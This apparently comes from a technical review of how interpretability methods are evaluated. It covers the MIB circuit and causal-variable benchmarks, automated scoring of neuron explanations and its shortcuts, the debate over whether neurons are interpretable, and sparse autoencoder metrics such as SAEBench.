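| Method A | 0 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| Method B | 0 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 1.19 | 0.29 |

Method B scores better on CPR because its circuits favor the right answer more strongly than the full model does, while Method A scores better on CMD because its circuits behave more like the model. Mueller and colleagues recommend CPR for finding the components that help with a task, and CMD for explaining everything the model does, including what hurts its performance.

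Most of the leading methods are versions of attribution patching. Patching every connection separately would take too long in a large model, so these methods estimate the effects from gradients. Some average the gradient over several intermediate steps, as Integrated Gradients does for saliency maps. The table gives each method's average CMD over eleven task-model combinations, calculated from the published scores. The last column shows how well each method found the known circuit in the InterpBench-style model.

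| Method | Average CMD (lower is better) | AUROC on the known circuit (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| Information flow routes (no patching) | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| Attribution patching of whole components, with steps | 0.32 | 0.62 |
| Attribution patching of connections, average activations | 0.19 | 0.78 |
| Attribution patching of connections | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| The same, with steps between activations | 0.09 | 0.81 |
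| The same, with steps between inputs | 0.07 | 0.71 |

The last method in the table, EAP-IG-inputs, did best overall, but only slightly better than the simpler version without steps. On the known circuit, however, the method that replaces activations with averages beats EAP-IG-inputs, although its CMD is almost three times as high. Mueller and colleagues point out that methods that search with activations from the alternative inputs have an advantage, because MIB evaluates circuits with the same kind of replacement. The known circuit comes from a single small model, so it can't show which ranking to trust, but it is a reason not to treat a good CMD as proof that a method finds the right connections.

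Exact patching of each connection was not always best either. Its CMD for IOI was 0.02 on GPT-2 small but 0.49 on Qwen-2.5. The researchers had to run it on fewer examples because it is slow, but they also point to a more basic limit, which is that testing connections one at a time doesn't show what happens when many are removed together.

### MIB's test of causal variables

The second track asks whether researchers can find where a model stores a particular intermediate result. Take the sum 17 + 25. Someone working it out on paper adds 7 and 5, carries the 1 and gets 42. To test whether a model does the same, a researcher proposes that certain directions in its activations hold the carried 1. The software runs the model on 17 + 25 but replaces those directions with their values from 30 + 47, where there is nothing to carry. If the proposal is right, the model should answer 32. The score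 is the percentage of such swaps that produce the predicted answer. (For IOI, the benchmark measures the error in the predicted logit difference instead.)

For multiple-choice questions, the variables are the position of the correct option and the answer itself. MIB also includes part of RAVEL, an earlier benchmark about cities, to test whether methods can separate a city's country from its continent and language.

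Mueller and colleagues compared five ways of choosing what to swap. The simplest swaps all the activations at one position in one layer. Three others each train a mask to select the most useful units of one kind: neurons (in MIB, the individual numbers that make up an activation), principal components (the directions along which activations vary most), or SAE latents. The fifth, distributed alignment search (DAS), learns new directions by training them so that the swaps produce the predicted answers.

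These are the results for Llama-3.1, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets:

| | Position of the option (colours) | Position of the option (science) | Carried 1 | A city's country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 77 (91) | 74 (84) | 54 (65) | 58 (64) |
| Raw neurons | 66 (73) | 69 (82) | 47 (58) | 53 (59) |
| Principal components | 53 (74) | 72 (83) | 37 (56) | 48 (54) |
| SAE latents | 58 (65) | 55 (67) | 38 (55) | 50 (57) |
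| All activations | 46 (68) | 47 (72) | 35 (45) | 47 (53) |

DAS had the highest average on all four. SAE latents did worse than raw neurons, which they are meant to improve on. The test used publicly available SAEs, so better ones might score higher. It also covers only variables someone has already thought of, whereas people often use SAEs to look for features they didn't expect.

No method found convincing evidence of a carried 1. The scores for Gemma-2 were at chance, and those for Llama-3.1 were only a little better. The models may store the carried 1 in a form that these methods can't find, or they may add without carrying, so a low score could mean either a bad method or a wrong hypothesis about the model.

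### Does MIB show real progress?

Mueller and colleagues concluded that there are clear differences between methods and that "there has been real progress in mechanistic interpretability". They make a good case for the first. The best circuit methods had about a tenth of the CMD of a random ranking, and the same few did well across most tasks and models.

The second conclusion needs more qualification. DAS is trained on the same kind of swaps that MIB uses to score it, and Mueller and colleagues say its success is unsurprising. They treat it as a target for methods that learn without such supervision. Newer methods weren't always better. Information flow routes (2024) did far worse than attribution patching (2023). The results show that researchers have become better at locating mechanisms and variables they specify in advance. How much progress that represents for the field depends on how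 much this kind of localization matters, and Mueller and colleagues describe any benchmark as "a claim as to what should be considered important to a field".

### The 2025 shared task

BlackboxNLP, a workshop on interpreting language models, used MIB for a public competition in 2025. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues report in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) that four teams entered ten methods. Three teams worked on circuits and one on causal variables. One of the circuit teams included Arad, Belinkov and other developers of MIB, so at most three teams came entirely from outside the group that built the benchmark.

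The circuit track had no clear winner. In *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025), Mondorf and colleagues averaged the scores that several methods gave each connection. On IOI, their best version reached a CPR of 2.43 on GPT-2 small, compared with 1.85 for EAP-IG-inputs, and 1.88 on Qwen-2.5, compared with 1.63. But exact patching had already reached 2.30 on GPT-2 small.

The team that included MIB developers discarded connections whose estimated effect switched between helping and hurting from one sample of prompts to another. This method had some of the best CMD scores, but there was little room left for improvement. On GPT-2 small, CMD fell from 0.03 to 0.02. The method did worse than plain attribution patching on the colour questions with Llama-3.1, scoring 0.45 compared with 0.09. The third team's method, which traces whole paths through the model, matched the best CMD on GPT-2 small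 but scored 0.57 on Qwen-2.5. Many results are missing because teams didn't test their methods on every model.

In the causal-variable track, the only team added non-linear functions to DAS. On Llama-3.1, the average score rose from 58 to 70 for a city's country and from 75 to 84 for its continent. The score for the carried 1 didn't improve. These gains are larger than those for circuits but harder to interpret. Arad and colleagues warn that a flexible enough method can find almost any variable, even one the model doesn't use, because the method can learn to compute it. Probes have the same problem. Arad and colleagues ask for more checks before anyone concludes that the model uses the new directions.

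### Scores that overshoot the model

Researchers have continued to use MIB in 2026. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* uses its circuit track to test a new way of computing attributions. *From Directions to Regions* and *Programmable Semantic Interventions* use its causal-variable tasks. *From Directions to Regions* reports that its unsupervised method beats the other unsupervised methods and often comes close to the supervised ones, though these results are from the validation data rather than the private test set.

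In September 2026, *Matryoshka attribution* reported that its method, MAttr, ranked first on the official circuit leaderboard with an average score of 5.6. This must be a CPR score, since the ideal CMD is 0. A circuit that matched the model at every size would score about 1, so MAttr's circuits prefer the right answer far more strongly than the models they are supposed to explain.

Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, examined MAttr's published circuits and found that its lead on CPR comes mostly from this overshoot. Over twelve combinations of task and model, MAttr's CMD averaged 0.92, compared with 0.24 for their own method. Random rankings had averaged 0.72 in the original benchmark, although those circuits consisted of connections rather than whole components. The researchers had an interest in their own method doing well, but CMD is one of MIB's own measures,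 and they also report that MAttr did better than their method when they capped faithfulness at 1 and gave more weight to small circuits.

In one example, the choice of summary score changes which of two methods wins. The first method recovers a behaviour with very small circuits, while the second recovers nothing until its circuits reach about 1% of the components, then overshoots. The second wins narrowly on both CPR (1.01 against 0.94) and CMD (0.05 against 0.06, where lower is better). MIB measures circuit size on a linear scale, so the step from 1% to 2% of the model counts the same as the step from 50% to 51%, although explanations are most useful when they are small. With more weight on small circuits, the first method wins by 0.76 to 0.59.

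DAS can also overshoot. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, compared copying a learned direction with copying the whole activation at the same place. When Qwen-2.5 processed film reviews, copying one DAS direction just before the output moved the output three times as far as copying the whole activation there. This can happen because the effects of the parts approximately add up to the effect of the whole. If one part moves the output by 3 units and the whole moves it by 1, the rest must push it back by about 2. Standard DAS training selects such directions because it keeps rewarding larger effects. When Tanyel and Ayvaz trained DAS to match the effect of the whole activation instead, most of the excess disappeared.

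This means that a stronger effect alone is not evidence of a better explanation, but it doesn't overturn MIB's ranking. Copying all the activations in MIB often changes things that should stay the same, such as a city's continent when only its country should change, so DAS can legitimately do better.

MIB also doesn't test whether a method can explain what the components do. A method can score perfectly by listing the right heads without identifying which ones detect repeated names and which ones copy names. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) points out that existing circuit benchmarks test only localization, and uses InterpBench's networks to test whether AI agents can explain each component's role.

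## Scoring written explanations of neurons automatically

Researchers often explain a neuron or an SAE latent with a short written description, such as "mentions of France". Circuit benchmarks don't test these descriptions, but software can check them on new inputs because each description implies when the neuron should be active. A language model can also write the descriptions, so researchers can explain and score every neuron in a network.

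### Matching units to labelled images

An early version of this idea came from vision research. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) combined several datasets into a collection of more than 60,000 images with labels for over a thousand concepts, including colours, textures, objects and scenes. Most of the labels mark the exact pixels that show the concept.

For each unit of a network, they marked the places in the images where its activation was among its top 0.5%. They then compared this region with the pixels labelled for each concept:

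overlap = pixels in both regions / pixels in at least one of them

Suppose a unit's region covers 200,000 pixels across all the images, the label "dog" covers 300,000, and the two share 100,000. The overlap is 100,000 / 400,000 = 0.25. Bau and colleagues counted a unit as a detector for its best-matching concept if the overlap was above 0.04. They then measured the network's interpretability by the number of different concepts that had a detector.

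When they replaced the units with random mixtures of units, this number fell sharply. But in the BERT study by Bolukbasi and colleagues, readers found patterns in random mixtures about as often as in single neurons. This difference may be because a fixed list of labels prevents people from inventing a pattern afterwards. However, with a fixed list, a unit counts as uninterpretable if it responds to something nobody thought to label.

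### Explain, simulate, correlate

OpenAI replaced the fixed list with free text. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), Bills, Cammarata and colleagues used GPT-4 to explain all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a much smaller model from 2019. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) credits this work with introducing the dominant approach to automated explanation. It has three steps:

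1. **Explain.** GPT-4 sees five passages that strongly activate the neuron, together with the activation on each token (a word or part of a word). It writes a short description of what the neuron responds to.
2. **Simulate.** GPT-4 gets only the description and some new passages. It predicts the neuron's activation on each token, on a scale from 0 to 10.
3. **Correlate.** Software compares the predictions with the real activations.

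If a is the real activation on a token, s is the simulated one, and ā and s̄ are their averages over all the tokens, then

score = Σ(a − ā)(s − s̄) / √[Σ(a − ā)² × Σ(s − s̄)²].

This is the Pearson correlation. A perfect simulation scores 1, and one unrelated to the neuron scores about 0. Here is an invented example with a single short passage and two candidate descriptions:

| | We | flew | to | Paris | and | Lyon | Score |
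|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 4 | |
| Simulated from "French cities" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0.93 |
| Simulated from "travel" | 0 | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0.29 |

The first description scores well even though its simulation overestimates both activations, because correlation ignores the overall scale.

Most scores were low. Only about 1,000 neurons, or 0.33%, had an explanation that scored 0.8 or more. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, sampled 400 of the neurons and found an average score of 0.16. A score may be low because the neuron has no simple description, because GPT-4 wrote a bad one, or because GPT-4 had a good one but simulated the neuron badly. Bills and colleagues reported that many neurons responded to "five or six different things with no discernible pattern". Scores were lower for larger models.

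OpenAI released its code, explanations, activations and simulations, so other researchers could check the explanations in ways the original score did not.

### High scores for wrong explanations

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, first tested the released explanations as claims about which inputs activate a neuron, measuring the precision and recall of each. For the explanation "years", precision is the share of years that activate the neuron, and recall is the share of activating inputs that are years. They then changed the neuron's activation to see whether the model's behaviour changed in ways related to the described concept. Even the highest-scoring explanations had many errors, and the neurons had little or no causal effect on the behaviour the explanations implied.

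An explanation can score well and still fail these tests because OpenAI ran the simulation on a mix of random passages and those that activated the neuron most strongly. Suppose a neuron responds only to years in the 1990s, but its description is "years". Random passages contain few years outside the 1990s, so the mistake lowers the score only slightly. The score also measures only how well the explanation predicts when a neuron is active, not what the neuron does to the model's output. OpenAI's researchers acknowledged that their explanations described correlations, not mechanisms.

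Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B that pushes the model towards the word "John" both in a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and in one about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when this neuron activates does not mention John.

### Cheaper scores: detection and fuzzing

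Simulation is expensive because the language model has to make a prediction for every token. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, introduced five cheaper scores. The two that spread most widely turn the task into yes-or-no questions:

- **Detection.** The scorer, which is a language model, reads the explanation and a passage. It answers whether the passage contains what the explanation describes.
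- **Fuzzing.** The passage has some tokens marked. The scorer answers whether the marked tokens are what the explanation describes, so the explanation has to identify the right words as well as the right passage.

Another of the five, intervention scoring, rates how interpretable the effects are when researchers change a latent's activation. It can therefore give credit to latents whose meaning lies in their effect on the output.

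EleutherAI, the research group behind this work, estimated that explaining 1.5 million GPT-2 latents would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods. At that price, researchers could compare whole dictionaries of latents. Paulo and colleagues concluded that SAE latents were much more interpretable than neurons, even when they kept only the most active neurons for each input. According to *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026), scores like these are a large part of why researchers now study learned features instead of neurons.

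EleutherAI released its software as Delphi. A related version runs on Neuronpedia, a public website where people browse latents and their explanations. The site hosts SAEs from OpenAI, EleutherAI, Goodfire and many academic groups. SAEBench, a suite of tests for SAEs, includes detection. Researchers also still use simulation. *NeuronScope* (2026), for example, presents the simulation correlation as a measure of an explanation's faithfulness. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) take a newer approach in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They train one model to describe a list of activations in words and another to reconstruct the activations from the description, instead of explaining when a neuron is active.

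The scores don't always agree with expert judgement. *automating interpretability with agents 2* describes a project in which an AI agent could test its hypotheses and steer the model before settling on an explanation. The agent matched Delphi's scores, and human experts with all of Neuronpedia's tools scored lower than both. Yet some of Delphi's explanations were factually wrong, and others were correct but unreadable. The experts may have written worse descriptions, but the scores may also measure something other than how useful an explanation is.

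### High scores on random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran a test that closely resembles the 2018 randomization tests for saliency maps. They trained SAEs on language models with random weights and scored explanations of the latents with the usual software. They used Pythia, a family of open models of different sizes, and randomized the weights in several ways. In many settings, the explanation scores and the measures of how well the SAEs reconstructed the activations were similar to those for SAEs on trained models.

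The explanations could still be accurate, because an SAE, like the probe on a random BERT model, can pick up differences between the input words. If a latent is active only on the word "France", describing it that way is accurate and deserves a high score, but reveals nothing the network has learned. A high average score therefore doesn't show that an SAE has found the concepts a model uses. Heap and colleagues want researchers to compare their results with those for a random network, which would at least show how much of a score depends on training.

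### Averages that hide the busiest latents

Researchers usually score an SAE by averaging the scores of randomly sampled latents. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind pointed out that this gives a latent active on half of all tokens the same weight as one active on one token in a hundred thousand. Someone who looks at the latents active on an ordinary sentence will mostly see the frequent ones.

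They imagined an SAE in which most latents each respond to one specific pair of words, while a few uninterpretable latents do all the work of reconstructing the activations. To put invented numbers on this, suppose 99,000 latents respond to word pairs, score 0.9 and are each active on one token in 100,000. Another 1,000 latents score 0 and are each active on half of all tokens. The ordinary average is 0.89. If f is how often a latent is active, the frequency-weighted average is

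Σ(f × score) / Σf = (0.99 × 0.9) / (0.99 + 500) ≈ 0.002.

Real SAEs have a milder form of this problem. Smith and colleagues trained SAEs with 131,000 latents on Google's Gemma 2 and found that the more often a latent was active, the lower its score tended to be. They also changed the training to discourage very frequent latents. Ordinary average scores showed no clear pattern across the types of SAE. When scores were weighted by how often each latent was active, SAEs trained the new way tended to beat the standard type they were based on, although another type scored best when few latents were active at once.

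They recommended reporting both averages. But they weren't sure the new SAEs were better, because training might have split each frequent latent into several less frequent ones that were just as hard to interpret. The frequent latents may also mean something that nobody has worked out yet.

### Settings that matter more than the SAE

A score needs to be repeatable before researchers can use it to compare SAEs. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* varied four settings that often differ between papers: the collection of texts, the random draw of examples, the language model that writes the explanations, and the wording of each explanation. It used about 250 latents at a time from SAEs on two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B.

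It measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from stable differences between latents. A value of 1 means each latent gets the same score every time, and values below 0.5 count as poor. The first number in each cell is for Pythia and the second for Apertus:

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection of texts | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 |
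| Random draw of examples | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 |
| Model writing the explanation | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 |
| Wording of the explanation | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 |

Detection scores were the most stable overall. Fuzzing scores were unreliable even when only the wording changed and the meaning should have stayed the same. Score changes between different sets of texts are harder to interpret, because a latent that responds to computer code may deserve a different score on Wikipedia. But scores were also unstable between two general collections of web text, where that reason is less convincing.

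For every score and both models, the four settings together accounted for more of the variation than the type of SAE did. The type of SAE mattered most for detection on Apertus, where it accounted for 11% of the variation, compared with 50% for the collection of texts. Which type of SAE did better also depended on the score. On Pythia, one type beat another by 0.44 standard deviations on simulation but trailed it by 0.01 on fuzzing.

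Averages over many latents are more trustworthy than these figures suggest, because random errors in individual scores partly cancel out. On Pythia, average detection scores stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four collections of texts, while average simulation scores varied more, from 0.567 to 0.705. The small effect of SAE type could also mean that the SAEs were about equally interpretable. Scores are less reliable for picking individual latents, for instance to steer a model. With simulation or detection, the ten best latents from one random draw overlapped with the ten best from another about as much as chance would predict, or less.

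### A rule that only counts marks

Varying the settings can't reveal a flaw they all share. Chen asked whether it is possible to get a high fuzzing score without reading the explanation, and it is, because of how the software marks the tokens.

Chen studied 1,001 fuzzing runs stored on Neuronpedia for 500 randomly chosen latents of GPT-2 small. Each run has 25 short passages, usually 20 in which the latent is active and 5 in which it isn't. In an active passage, the software marks every token whose activation is at least 30% of the strongest one. In an inactive passage, it marks random tokens instead, as many as the average number of active tokens in the active passages, rounded up.

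These two procedures count different tokens. If every active passage has three active tokens, with activations of 1, 2 and 10, only the last reaches the 30% threshold, so each active passage gets one mark. Each inactive passage gets three because n is 3. In the real runs, active passages had 1.9 marks on average and inactive ones had 3.6.

Chen's rule answers "no" if a passage has exactly n marks and "yes" otherwise. To compare it with the language models, Chen used balanced accuracy:

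balanced accuracy = (share of active passages judged correctly + share of inactive passages judged correctly) / 2

A scorer that always answers "yes" gets 0.5, even though most of the passages are active. The table compares the language models with the rule and with three variants that don't need n. The Gemma results come from only 27 runs on 12 latents.

| | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
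| Language models reading the explanation | 0.838 | 0.794 |
| "Yes" unless the passage has n marks | 0.969 | 0.981 |
| "Yes" if it has fewer marks than the highest count in the run | 0.905 | 0.837 |
| "Yes" if its marks form one unbroken span | 0.924 | 0.730 |
| "Yes" unless it has the run's most common number of marks | 0.173 | 0.442 |

The score of 0.969 depends on knowing n. The software calculates n from the activations in the active passages, so whoever applies the rule already has part of the answer. Without n, they have to guess it from the marks. The highest count in a run is a good guess for GPT-2, where it equals n in 875 of the 1,001 runs. The most common count is a very poor guess because most passages in a run are active, so it usually describes those passages.

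Chen thought of the three variants after seeing the data, which makes their scores look better than they should, so Chen fixed the highest-count and unbroken-span rules in advance and tested them on 500 new latents. They scored 0.902 and 0.913, compared with 0.844 for the language models. This suggests that the shortcut works without n on GPT-2, but on Gemma only the rule that uses n clearly beats the language models. The highest-count rule leads by 0.044 there, with an uncertainty interval from −0.134 to 0.171.

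Neuronpedia stores the scorers' answers but not the marks, so Chen reconstructed the marks by rerunning the same software. The software also shuffles the passages, and the reconstruction reproduced the stored order in all 2,030 runs Chen used.

The current version of Delphi has a similar flaw. It always marks the same position in an inactive passage, and a rule that checks only that position scores 0.978. SAEBench avoids this problem because its detection task uses no marks.

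In OpenAI's simulation files, each neuron's five most strongly activating passages come first. Predicting 1 for every token in those five and 0 everywhere else gives an average correlation of 0.23, compared with 0.16 for GPT-4's simulations. GPT-4 didn't see the order, so it couldn't have used it. But the result shows how much of a score can come from knowing which passages activate a neuron, without knowing which words in them do.

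### Why the rankings may still be right

Chen tested whether the language models had used the shortcut in the data by replacing the marks in the inactive passages with marks copied from active ones, so that counting them no longer helped. The rule's accuracy fell to 0.499, but the score from Llama-3.1-70B, one of the original scorers, changed by only −0.001. If the model had been counting marks, it should have done much worse.

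Gemini 2.0 Flash, the other main scorer, may have used a different shortcut. Neuronpedia cuts its GPT-2 passages so that the strongest activation is usually on the middle token, and the marks in inactive passages almost never fall there, so a scorer could take a marked middle token as a sign that the passage is active. Gemini accepted active passages 24 percentage points less often when the middle token was unmarked. For Llama the difference was about 4 points, which could be chance. Active passages with an unmarked middle token may also be harder to judge for other reasons.

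Shortcuts may raise the scores of every latent and leave the ranking unchanged. Chen tested this on 49 latents with simulation scores from Jev, a commercial model that chooses between fixed answers. Jev's scores on Neuronpedia's passages had a rank correlation of 0.73 with its scores on passages cut at random places, and of 0.51 with the scores from always predicting the middle token. By the criterion Chen set in advance, this didn't show that the shortcut changed the ranking.

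Chen also looked at a published comparison in which an SAE with 131,000 latents had a fuzzing score 0.03 higher than one with 16,000. The counting rule scored 0.028 lower on the larger SAE, so a scorer that relied on counting would have narrowed the published gap, not created it. When Chen removed the clue and rescored both SAEs with Llama, the gap changed by only 0.004.

These tests don't establish that published rankings are right either. When Chen planted a clue about the middle token in real passages, Jev's scores rose but its ranking hardly changed, so the test had no wrong ranking to detect. In the comparison of the two SAEs, Llama scored the smaller one higher even with the original marks, although the difference could be chance. Chen did show that a fuzzing score of 0.84 on these passages is not, by itself, evidence that the explanation is good.

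Cutting passages at random places can fix the flaw. On such passages, Jev's predictions had an average correlation of 0.33 with the real activations when Jev was given the right explanations, and 0.01 when the explanations were shuffled among the latents. An open model with 8 billion parameters scored 0.19 and 0.02. Chen recommends reporting each score next to the best score possible without the explanation, and checking that a shuffled explanation does no better than that.

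### Goodfire's case for neurons

Automated scores also matter to a dispute that began in late 2026 about whether researchers gave up on neurons too early. Nick Cammarata, who started OpenAI's 2023 project and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in October that they had. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he recalls that the OpenAI project found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. He now estimates that in Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main job, and another 7% or so have two related jobs. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reported that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work while OpenAI was discussing acquiring or partnering with Goodfire.

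The models, the tools and the definition of "interpretable" all changed as the figure rose from 1.7% to 90%, so the rise does not measure progress. Cammarata notes that the figure depends on how far one looks into weak activations and on what counts as one thing, and he warns against optimizing for a single score.

More direct evidence comes from Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, also at Goodfire. They had AI agents run experiments on the neurons of a newer model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and write descriptions. They then tested the descriptions in several ways:

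- A language model given a description could tell text that activates the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.
- When the researchers ablated a neuron and put simulated activations in its place, this recovered 73% of the damage that could be recovered. The test covered only strong activations.
- From a description, a language model could write text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

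The 95% is the weakest of these results because random text is easy to rule out, so a description that is much too broad can pass, as in the example of the neuron for years in the 1990s. The other two tests are harder to pass with a bad description. The simulation test also measures whether the description captures what matters to the model's output, which a correlation with activations doesn't. But both tests focus on strong activations, so they provide less evidence about the rest of a neuron's behaviour.

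Tigges and colleagues defend this focus by showing that weak activations matter little. When they ablated the weakest 92.2% of activations in the parts of the network they studied, the model's loss, a measure of its prediction errors, rose by only 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) objected that this figure came from a single model. With the same limit on the rise in loss, the smallest Gemma 3 model needed 37.9% of its neurons for each token and the largest 21.5%. Although the share fell with size, the largest model needed about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest. Even if each neuron has a short description, a reader may therefore need to go through a great many of them to understand a single prediction.

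The choice of texts could also matter. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asked for tests on gibberish, on attempts to trick a model into ignoring its safety training, and on patterns the model has to learn from the prompt itself. People want interpretability most for unexpected behaviour, where descriptions that work on ordinary text may fail.

Other research supports returning to neurons. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* studied transcoders, relatives of SAEs that imitate a layer's calculation instead of reconstructing its activations. It found that many of their learned features track a single neuron, and that the strongest neuron activations are about as interpretable as those of the learned features. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* found that circuits need no more neurons than SAE latents. These results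 are hard to reconcile with Paulo and colleagues' finding that latents are much more interpretable than even the most active neurons. To settle the question, researchers would need to score neurons and latents from the same model on the same texts, and include a random network and shuffled explanations for comparison.

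## Scoring sparse autoencoders

Explanation scores rate latents one at a time. To compare whole SAEs, researchers in 2023 and 2024 relied mainly on how many latents are active at once and how well the model still works when the SAE's output replaces its real activations. Both are easy to compute for any model, but they don't show whether the latents correspond to anything the model represents.

### Sparsity and reconstruction

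A basic SAE does two calculations:

h = ReLU(W_E x + b_E)

x̂ = W_D h + b_D

Here x is the list of activations the SAE reads from the model, for example 2,304 numbers in Google's Gemma-2-2B. The encoder (W_E and b_E) turns x into h, a much longer list with one activation per latent. The ReLU leaves most latents inactive. The decoder (W_D and b_D) multiplies each active latent's direction by its activation and adds up the results to get the reconstruction x̂. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to minimize

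‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁.

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is a constant λ times the sum of the latents' activations. A larger λ leaves fewer latents active.

L0 is the average number of latents active on an input. If three inputs activate 40, 60 and 80 latents, L0 is 60. To find out how much of the model's performance survives, researchers measure its prediction loss three times: with the original activations (H_orig), with the SAE's reconstruction (H*), and with the activations set to zero (H₀). Then

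loss recovered = (H* − H₀) / (H_orig − H₀).

Suppose the loss is 3.0 for the original model, 3.4 when the autoencoder's reconstruction replaces the activations, and 11.0 when the activations are set to zero. Loss recovered is then (3.4 − 11.0) / (3.0 − 11.0) = 0.95. The score is this close to 1 only because setting the activations to zero raises the loss so much. Using the reconstruction still lowers the probability the model typically gives the correct next token from about 5% to 3.3%.

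An SAE can reconstruct activations better if more latents are active, but then people have more latents to read. Researchers therefore plotted reconstruction against L0, the average number of latents active per input, and preferred whichever design reconstructed better at the same L0. The earlier training loss penalized the size of the latents' activations instead of the number of active latents, so an SAE could lower its loss by shrinking every activation. Several new designs fixed this. TopK SAEs keep only the k largest activations for each input. BatchTopK SAEs apply the limit to a whole batch, so some inputs can use more latents than others. JumpReLU SAEs learn a separate threshold for each latent and set activations below it to zero.

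This trade-off can favour SAEs that explain very little. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) points out that an infinitely large SAE could in theory reconstruct everything perfectly with one active latent per input. A more realistic problem is feature absorption. If an SAE has one latent for pigs and another for mammals, both are active when a text mentions a pig. The SAE can lower its L0 by making the mammal latent active for every mammal except pigs. The reconstruction is just as good, but anyone who interprets that latent as "mammals" will be wrong about pigs.

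### Chess and Othello as an answer key

Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, tested SAEs on two small language models for which they could list many of the likely features in advance. One model was trained on 16 million human chess games and the other on 20 million random Othello games. The training data contained only lists of moves, but the chess model apparently represents the board, since it predicts a legal move 99.8% of the time and linear probes can read the position of nearly every piece from its activations.

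The answer key for chess has 768 entries, one for each of the 12 kinds of piece on each of the 64 squares. The one for Othello has 128. The researchers treated each latent as a detector that is either on or off, and rated it by F1, which combines precision (how often the latent is right when it is on) and recall (how many of the cases it catches):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

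Coverage is the F1 score of the best latent for each entry, averaged over all entries. For board reconstruction, the researchers used 1,000 games to find latents with at least 95% precision for some entry. They then filled in the boards of 1,000 other games using only those latents and computed the F1 score of the result.

| | Chess: coverage | Chess: reconstruction | Othello: coverage | Othello: reconstruction |
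|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best SAE, random model | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Best SAE, trained model | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probes | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Coverage is much lower than reconstruction, probably because many latents are narrow. For example, a latent that activates only when a knight is on f3 and certain pawns have moved has a precision of 1 for the knight, but its recall may be only 0.3 because it misses 70% of the positions with a knight there. Its F1 is then 2 × 1 × 0.3 / 1.3 = 0.46, yet several such latents together can locate the knight reliably. The SAEs therefore captured most of the board, but rarely with one latent per piece and square.

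SAEs trained on a random model did badly on the new measures, coverage and reconstruction, although they had often matched ordinary SAEs on automated explanation scores. SAEs with 4,096 and 8,192 latents did equally well on the older measures, L0 and loss recovered, but the larger ones had better coverage and reconstruction. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledged that the method works only for board games and depends on the researchers' list.

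### The eight measures in SAEBench

Nobody can write such a list for an ordinary language model. SAEBench, whose developers include several people from the board-game project, instead combines eight measures of things people want from an SAE:

- **Loss recovered**, compared at the same L0.
- **Automated interpretability** is a detection score for the latents' written descriptions.
- **Sparse probing** picks the few latents most related to a concept, such as a profession or a programming language, and trains a linear probe on those alone.
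- **Feature absorption** measures how far the main latents for a first letter, such as S, miss words that start with it because other latents have taken over.
- **Unlearning** tests whether suppressing some latents removes hazardous knowledge of biology but leaves other knowledge intact.
- **RAVEL** copies latents from one name to another to change a single fact. After a good swap from Tokyo to Paris, the model places Paris in Japan but still answers that people there speak French.
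- **Spurious correlation removal (SCR)** starts with a classifier trained on texts in which every professor is a man and every nurse a woman. It ablates the latents most related to gender and measures how much better the classifier then recognizes the professions.
- **Targeted probe perturbation (TPP)** ablates the latents that matter most for one class, such as dentists. The score is the drop in accuracy for that class minus the average drop for the other classes.

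SCR is the share of the possible improvement that the ablation achieves. If the biased classifier is 65% accurate, an unbiased one is 95% accurate, and the ablation raises the biased classifier's accuracy to 77%, the score is (77 − 65) / (95 − 65) = 0.40.

Karvonen and colleagues trained and released more than 200 SAEs to compare on these measures. The SAEs cover seven designs and three sizes, from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, and most were trained on the same data in the same order. The results are on Neuronpedia, where people can plot any measure against any other.

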